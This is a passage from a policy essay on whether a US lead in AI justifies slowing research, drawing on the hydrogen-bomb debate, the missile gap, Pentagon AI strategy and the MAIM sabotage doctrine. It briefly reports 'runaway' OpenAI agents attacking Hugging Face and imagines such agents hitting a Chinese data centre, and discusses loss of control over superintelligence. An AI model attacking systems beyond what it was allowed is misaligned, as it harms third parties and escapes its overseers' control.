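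Secure facilities cost little compared with the models they would protect. IFP cites RAND's estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration data centre and $277 million to $345 million for a full-sized one. Every lab with a frontier model would still need security on that scale, because a thief would need to steal only one model.

### A small lead that compounds

The formula assumes constant speeds, but once AI does much of the research, labs with better AI and more chips to run it on speed up further. As Epoch AI points out, the gap between rich and poor labs could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed fixed.

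That favours the US as long as American labs may use their best systems for research. A rule against this could give the rival the advantage. Suppose AI doubles the speed of research once it reaches a certain level, the leader would reach that level in three months at full speed, and China is seven months behind.

- At half speed, American labs reach the level after six months. If they must wait nine months before using the new system in research, they get the speedup in month 15.
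- At three-quarters of its old speed, China reaches the level in the fourteenth month and can use the system at once.

The US would still have the better model that month, but China would be improving faster. Regulators who planned to relax the rules if China sped up would have to do so before the speedup showed in any public Chinese model.

Copying could also matter more at this stage. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that each generation of distilled models locks in gains just as AI begins to speed up AI research. MiniMax already claims that one of its models helped to train itself. AI Under Heaven adds that a Chinese lab that distilled a self-improving system would never need to copy again. According to Hindustan Times, some Chinese researchers instead expect copying to matter less, because self-improvement may need sophisticated infrastructure that labs dependent on copying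 won't have built.

### Rivals at home

*u* is close to 1 for a single American company because its domestic rivals have plenty of chips and their own research. If the company ran at half speed, it would lose a two-month lead in four months.

The national calculations therefore assume a common rule. mtslive's *America First*, a blog post from August, argues that coordination among American labs might be enough to slow the whole field without a treaty if Chinese progress depends on American progress. The post describes this as speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign model derives from American ones.

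### The number that matters most

The whole argument depends on that measurement. The share *s* determines how fast China would go if the US slowed, and it matters more the longer the slowdown lasts. After a year at half speed, a seven-month US lead shrinks to one month if *s* is zero and to five months if *s* is two-thirds. After two years, the US is five months behind if *s* is zero and three months ahead if it is two-thirds. An error in the estimate of the present lead, by contrast, shifts the result by the same number of months however long the slowdown lasts.

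Most published estimates attribute about half of Chinese labs' ability to stay close to drafting, but they share much of their evidence. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk reports that other estimates are similar, with fairly high variance. War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, says that working out distillation's share of China's progress would be complex. IFP's figure depends on small experiments and the 16-to-one ratio, and the AI Futures Project's figures are forecasters' judgements. No leader has slowed down for long enough to show what the followers do.

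The restrictions of late 2026 may provide the best evidence so far. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that tighter defences against distillation could widen the gap from between three and six months to about nine. Growth that large would suggest that copying mattered. But the US restricted chip rentals in the same weeks, so it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

A trial slowdown would test the share directly, but slowly. With the leader at half speed, the lead would shrink by a quarter of a month more each month if China kept going at full speed (*u* = 1) than if it slowed to three-quarters speed. The Epoch Capabilities Index can't reliably distinguish gaps that differ by less than about three and a half months, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart for more than a year.

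## Does a large advantage remove the case for escalation?

A government can slow its AI research and still put its existing systems into more weapons. Whether it needs those weapons is a separate question from whether its lead is large enough to slow research. The argument for not building them is that a country far enough ahead already has most of the safety that weapons can provide. If it can survive any attack and still destroy the attacker, a bigger or faster weapon adds little protection and may lead its rival to build more.

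The argument depends on three conditions:

- The leader knows that it is ahead.
- The rival is slow enough that the leader could answer a new weapon before it mattered.
- More building would not add much to the advantage the leader already has.

Suppose the leader needs *d* months to notice that its rival has a new weapon and *b* months to build its own, while the rival needs *r* months after its first success to make enough of them to matter. The condition about speed is met, and the leader can wait, if *d* + *b* is less than *r*. If noticing takes one month, building takes 24 and the rival needs 48 to fill its arsenal, the leader has 23 months to spare. If the rival could use the weapon at once, the leader would have no time to spare, and its existing weapons would have to be enough to counter it.

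American officials twice had to judge these conditions during the Cold War, and both cases are now well documented.

### The advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb

In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending a four-year American monopoly. A group that included the physicist Edward Teller wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. Adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, limited only by the size of bomb that a plane or ship could carry.

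The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, consulted its scientific advisers. The General Advisory Committee (1949) met at the end of October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort, although they gave it a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They thought that nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets, and they knew of no peaceful use for it. They also couldn't tell whether it would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs.

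Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, wanted the US to renounce the Super unconditionally. They did not think an American programme would deter the Soviet Union from building one, and they argued that if the Soviets used it, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" to using a Super. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the US would probably detect another country's preparations for a test even without inspections, and could retaliate with its existing atomic bombs.

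The advisers wanted studies of how to produce more nuclear material, more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and tests of "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient. They did not propose a general slowdown, and the Soviet Union could reasonably have seen their recommendations as escalation.

It was also unclear how permanent the renunciation would be. The majority wrote that a super bomb should never be produced. But according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, when the government later questioned Oppenheimer's loyalty, he testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent".

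The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against the Super. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the commissioners agreed that the Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the US, and that by 1956 the Super might not greatly increase the area the US could destroy. The majority argued that the US would be about as safe without the weapon, and their case didn't depend on the Soviet Union being slow to build one. Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, called a decision not to build it a gesture of good faith, and easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. He wanted an early review if new arms talks failed.

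### The case for building it

Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, thought the advisers contradicted themselves. If the Super could do no more than the existing arsenal, they had no reason to single it out, and if it was a new order of weapon, it must matter in war. He calculated that the US would need 23 atomic bombs to match a Super that destroyed 150 square miles, and 143 to match one that destroyed 1,000. An attacker with half a dozen Supers could use them on the largest industrial areas and save its atomic bombs for airfields and naval bases. It would then face far fewer of the reprisals the advisers were counting on.

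This is the best objection to the advisers' argument, because a large stockpile deters an attacker only if enough of it survives. But McMahon's figures partly support the advisers. He reported that Moscow and Leningrad had areas of only about 120 and 110 square miles. At the area per bomb he used, about 18 atomic bombs would have covered Moscow. The US had more big cities than the Soviet Union, so it had more to fear from the Super and less use for it.

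McMahon also doubted that anyone knew how far behind the Soviet Union was. The first Soviet atomic bomb had come three years earlier than American intelligence expected, and he thought people who now said the Soviets would need a decade to build the Super were repeating the mistake. He dismissed Fermi and Rabi's pledge as a "mere paper pledge" and saw little benefit in detecting a Soviet test if the US was by then too far behind to catch up.

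In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), Lewis Strauss objected to Smyth's idea that the decision would be easy to reverse. Strauss, one of the two commissioners in the minority, thought the Kremlin would not believe an American renunciation and might take a later reversal during a crisis as a sign of hostile intent. His colleague Gordon Dean feared that a renunciation would shake America's allies in Western Europe. Both men wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first and to build the bomb if that failed.

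The Joint Chiefs of Staff were blunter, writing in *The United States Military Position* (1949) that a Soviet monopoly of the bomb "would be intolerable" and that American restraint would not stop others from building it. On January 31, 1950, President Truman (1950) directed the commission to find out whether the bomb was feasible, and told its chairman that he would announce the work publicly.

### What delay would have cost

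The US tested its first Super in November 1952. It released as much energy as ten million tons of TNT, about 1,000 times as much as the first atomic bombs. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and had a yield of a few hundred thousand tons of TNT, and in November 1955 it tested a true Super.

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the country's two nuclear weapons laboratories, worked out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what might have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He wrote after the government had declassified most of the committee's report in 1974. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored the American example, and that the US would have followed the rest of the advice and improved its atomic bombs. In November 1952 the US did test an atomic bomb with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT, which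 was at least as powerful as the Soviet bomb of August 1953.

In York's account, the US would have detected the August 1953 test, seen that it involved fusion, and started a crash programme. By then it would have had faster computers, three more years of theory, and data from the booster tests. He thinks the US would have taken 25 to 32 months to test a Super.

| | First American Super | First Soviet Super |
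|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

At worst, the US would have tested its bomb five months after the Soviet Union. York argues that this would not have mattered, because a country typically needs several years to build a large number of weapons after a first test, and the US could produce them faster. The American atomic arsenal would have protected the US in the meantime.

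York thinks the Soviet Super would have come later if the United States had not built one, because the 1952 test showed Soviet scientists that a better design existed. The fallout may also have given them clues to how it worked. DeepSeek benefited similarly from OpenAI's first reasoning model. A leader that holds back also avoids helping its rivals in this way.

The dates in both alternatives are guesses. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam were finishing calculations for a 1951 test when they found the design that made the Super practical. The government had added that test in response to the first Soviet bomb, and without it Teller and Ulam might have found the design later. York also doesn't estimate how Western Europe would have reacted if the Soviets had tested a Super first, a possibility that worried Dean.

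York also knew how long the Soviets had taken, which Truman could not have known. In 1949 the advisers doubted that the Soviet Union would succeed within a decade, while Strauss thought the bomb would take about two years to perfect and that the Soviets might already be well along. The Soviets took six years. The advisers' estimate was wrong, but their case still held because the existing stockpile gave the US time to respond even to a faster rival.

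The history gives much less support to the hope that American restraint would set an example. The United States and the Soviet Union both started high-priority hydrogen bomb programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. York himself thought there was a much less than even chance that American restraint would have led to an agreement against the weapon, though he thought the possible benefit justified some risk.

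### The missile gap

Eight years after the debate over the Super, the US was ahead in long-range missiles, or soon would be, but believed it was behind. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the US from Soviet territory. In October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned of a "missile gap".

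The American armed services and the CIA disagreed widely about how many ICBMs the Soviets would have by the middle of 1961. Bird and Bird give the estimates from 1960 in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history that the CIA published. Gresham, a military historian, gives the national estimate of June 1961, and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) gives the September figures.

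| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs or launchers, mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | About 200 |
| CIA, 1960 | Between the other two |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | About 50 |
| National estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 |
| National estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

Later accounts put the true number at about four. Bird and Bird conclude that the US led in missile programmes by 1961 and probably as early as 1959.

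The estimates were wrong for several reasons. The Soviet Union kept foreigners away from its missile sites, so analysts relied mostly on a few test flights and rough guesses about factories. The highest estimate came from the Air Force, which would gain most from a larger threat. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced in 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. But the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and American analysts later concluded that the Soviets had decided to build only a few while they developed a better one.

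To end the argument, the US had to show that the missiles were not there, which meant looking everywhere they might be. U-2 spy planes had photographed too little of the Soviet Union. The first fully successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, took more usable pictures than all 24 earlier U-2 flights. In 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovskiy, reported that Khrushchev had been bluffing. Even then, the Air Force expected 250 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, and the other agencies expected 75 to 125.

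After the Soviet successes of 1957, the mistake led the US to start or accelerate about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time. Gresham writes that the head of the Air Force's bomber and missile command pressed for about 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times as many as the US eventually built.

The fear behind these decisions was partly about the vulnerability of American bombers. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate* warned that, if the Soviets built missiles at the highest rate it considered, by about mid-1961 they could count on severely damaging most of the American bomber bases in one salvo. Missiles on submarines or in hardened silos would have addressed that problem, while more bombers on the same bases would not. Even a country with a much larger arsenal may therefore have a good reason to build new weapons if they make its arsenal harder to destroy.

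The size of the lead also depended on what the analysts counted. In September 1961 they estimated that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. The US was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, but that did little to reassure allies within range of the medium-range ones.

The American lead also didn't make the Soviet Union more cautious once both sides knew about it. In 1962 Khrushchev sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, within range of American cities. Historians commonly cite offsetting the American advantage as one of his motives. This looks a lot like the laggard's gamble in the model by Stafford and colleagues, since he moved a weaker weapon into a riskier position.

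Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test its makers' claims, so a boast like Khrushchev's would not last long. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is difficult to count, unlike planes and missiles. No satellite could show that China had no secret project. American officials who feared one would be as uncertain as the analysts of 1960, with little hope of photographs to settle the question.

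### Speed as American military policy

The Trump administration draws the opposite conclusion from the American advantage. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department (renamed the Department of War), issued an AI strategy that orders the armed forces to become "AI-first". In it he writes that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. He treats military AI as a race in which speed wins, and lists American strengths in computing, models and combat data as advantages to exploit.

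The strategy calls for the department to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it lets a new board waive internal rules that the law doesn't require. Planned uses range from office work to drone swarms and AI agents that help commanders choose and attack targets. Hegseth also wants contracts that permit "any lawful use" of a company's models, which would stop companies from adding their own limits.

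Anthropic refused to drop two such limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. The Pentagon blacklisted the company in March, according to The New Indian Express. Anthropic's main argument about weapons was that today's models aren't reliable enough, which would be true whether the US was ahead or behind.

Hegseth's reasoning resembles McMahon's. Delay could lose a war, while the harm from a flawed system seems limited. Whether that harm is limited depends on how the system fails. If a logistics program orders the wrong parts, the mistake is minor and the army learns from it. An autonomous weapon that attacks the wrong ship in a crisis could start the war that the strategy is supposed to win. A 30-day deadline also leaves little time to find out which kind of failure a new model is likely to produce. The attack on Hugging Face showed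 that even a test can do harm.

### Where holding back would cost the US least

The case for restraint is clearest for decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The US keeps many of its warheads on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so it could retaliate hours or days after an attack. AI that made the decision faster would add almost nothing to deterrence. It could also make a catastrophic mistake because it missed something a person would notice or because an adversary had manipulated it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that both governments saw little to gain from handing them to AI.

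Rendall and colleagues worry more about countries that are falling behind. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the "dead hand", to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. A weaker state that feared a disarming strike could see automation as the only way to guarantee retaliation. The leading country can easily keep humans in control of its own launch decisions, but a larger advantage gives its rivals more reason to automate theirs.

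AI could also help with the tasks around a launch decision. A system that sorted false alarms from real ones might give a president more time, and Rendall and colleagues grant that delegating some judgements could make decisions more rational. Holding back here would mean keeping AI away from the decision itself while still allowing it in some of the computers that handle warnings.

Autonomous weapons are a harder case, because conventional forces have no equivalent of a stockpile that is already big enough. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone, the drone has to steer itself or crash. Against a large swarm, a human who approves every shot may be too slow. A country could have better AI than its rival and still lose ships because it had fewer drones or slower defences, so building more weapons does improve its position.

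The lead still gives the US some choice about which systems to build first. It could prioritise defences that shoot down missiles and drones, where mistakes usually do less harm, and delay weapons that hunt people over a wide area. The risk of waiting would then depend on how quickly it could catch up. In York's account, delay carried little risk because weapons took years to manufacture. But new software can be installed on thousands of existing drones almost as soon as it works. A government that builds the hardware and delays the software could therefore answer a rival quickly, although the rival would see the hardware and might not believe the government was holding back.

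The interval may be even shorter for hacking. A state that controlled a lab's unreleased model could attack with it from the first day, months before outsiders knew it existed. In the earlier formula, *d* could be several months and *r* close to zero. A leader that waited for proof would be too late to match the model, so its safety would depend on defences that already worked.

### When a growing lead invites sabotage

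Political scientists call it a *security dilemma* when one country's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. Even if neither wants a war, the second country arms in response, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

Rendall and colleagues argue that AI makes the problem worse. Nobody can count AI capability, so two governments may both believe they would win. One may enter a crisis unaware that the other has already hacked its systems. Some analysts also fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missiles or make missile defence reliable, leaving the laggard unable to retaliate. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts this because simple countermeasures might defeat even a superintelligence. Even if he is right, a government that suspected it was about to lose its deterrent could be quicker to attack.

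Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They called their strategy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would attack if both were sure to be destroyed.

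1. If one state gained sole control of superintelligence, it could dominate the others. If it lost control, everyone would suffer. Rivals can accept neither.
2. Rivals have ways to stop the project before it succeeds. They could corrupt a training run, hack the data centre, cut its power or, as a last resort, bomb it.
3. A state that tries to win outright should therefore expect sabotage, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to try.

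Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes the relationship between the major AI powers. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing what would provoke an attack, building large data centres away from cities, and letting rivals see enough to know that a project isn't a bid for dominance. They oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China would notice it and respond.

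If they are right, a lead can be large enough to endanger the leader, as Katzke and Futerman also argue. Restraint would then protect both the leader and the rival by keeping the leader's project below the level that provokes an attack.

Critics doubt nearly every step. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that attacks would delay a project without ending it. The US could repair a damaged data centre or move the work elsewhere, and it would be much angrier and more careful afterwards. Mutual assured destruction relied on the threat of a punishment that no country could recover from. A threat to set a rival back by some months is much weaker, though a few months might be enough for a country that was only just behind.

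Others ask when the attack would come. In the Cold War, the line was obvious: the launch of nuclear weapons. Under MAIM, a government would have to judge whether a rival's research was about to become decisive. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this an observability problem. A government could attack a harmless project or miss a real breakthrough, especially one that came from better methods rather than more chips. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the race to superintelligence, argues that rivals would have to act well before AI could improve itself, because by then it might be too late. Drawing the line earlier would protect better against a breakthrough, but it would also expose more ordinary research to attack.

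Governments could also misjudge who is behind an attack. Hugging Face did not know at first that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. If runaway American agents attacked a Chinese data centre, Beijing could easily take it for sabotage, even though neither government had ordered the attack.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that sabotage doesn't have to be certain to deter and, more convincingly, that governments will consider it whether or not anyone writes a strategy around it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments take superintelligence seriously enough to attack over it. But if a lead became large enough to change those governments' minds, the leader would be safer having thought about sabotage beforehand.

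### What a rival would have to see

Restraint can only calm a rival that notices it and believes it. American restraint over the Super might not have calmed the Soviets. Strauss thought Stalin's government would dismiss any promise, and the Soviet programme began at about the same time as the American one, too early for either side's restraint to influence the other. York argues that restraint would have worked by denying the Soviets a demonstration, which would not have required them to trust the United States.

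Arms agreements have mostly covered things that the other side could check from a distance. The New Indian Express's columnist gives two examples. The 1963 test ban covered explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, and left out underground tests, which they could not detect. The SALT agreements of the 1970s limited missiles, which satellites could count. Amodei cites SALT as a model for a speed limit on self-improving AI. But a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

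Promises about AI differ a good deal in how much a rival could check.

| American restraint | What China could see from outside | How quickly the US could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Building fewer data centres | Construction and power lines, by satellite | Years |
| Fielding fewer drones | Factories, exercises and bases, in part | Months to years |
| Keeping a human in control of each drone's attacks | Almost nothing | As fast as a software update |
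| Capping the compute for AI research | Almost nothing | Days |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Nothing | Unclear |

The times are rough judgements, but the pattern is a problem for pacing. The measures that a rival could verify most easily are slow to reverse, which would reassure the rival but make a leader hesitate to adopt them. Pacing advocates prefer measures that the US can undo quickly if China speeds up. To Beijing, a cap that the US could lift within days looks like a temporary pause, especially if American companies keep buying chips during it.

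Smyth and Strauss also disagreed about this. A reversible decision does the leader less harm if it turns out to be wrong, as Smyth thought, but lifting the restraint during a crisis could alarm the rival more than if the leader had never held back. The leader could reduce this problem by announcing in advance what would end the restraint, such as a Chinese model above a stated level. Smyth opposed naming such conditions because he didn't want the talks to take place under the threat of the bomb.

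To verify a research cap, China would need someone inside American data centres. The evaluators whom Amodei wants to embed in AI companies could do part of the job, but a suspicious Chinese government would have to trust them. The New Indian Express's columnist notes that bank examiners work for the supervisor, whereas AI companies would invite and contract these evaluators and could redact some of their reports. David Sacks has complained that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. If those ties make an American official distrust the evaluators, Chinese officials are unlikely to accept their findings.

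Companies that slow down are supposed to use the time to keep Chinese spies out, but better security also makes it harder for Beijing to learn what they are doing. During the Cold War, spy satellites showed each side roughly what weapons the other had without revealing how to build them. AI has no equivalent yet. A meter on the chips that reported only how much computing went into training might provide one, if both sides trusted it.

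The US could share some useful information with China without inspectors. It could tell China before pausing or restarting a large training run, or quickly admit that an attack had come from runaway agents. The AI dialogue that Trump and Xi set up already covers serious incidents, so it could carry these messages.
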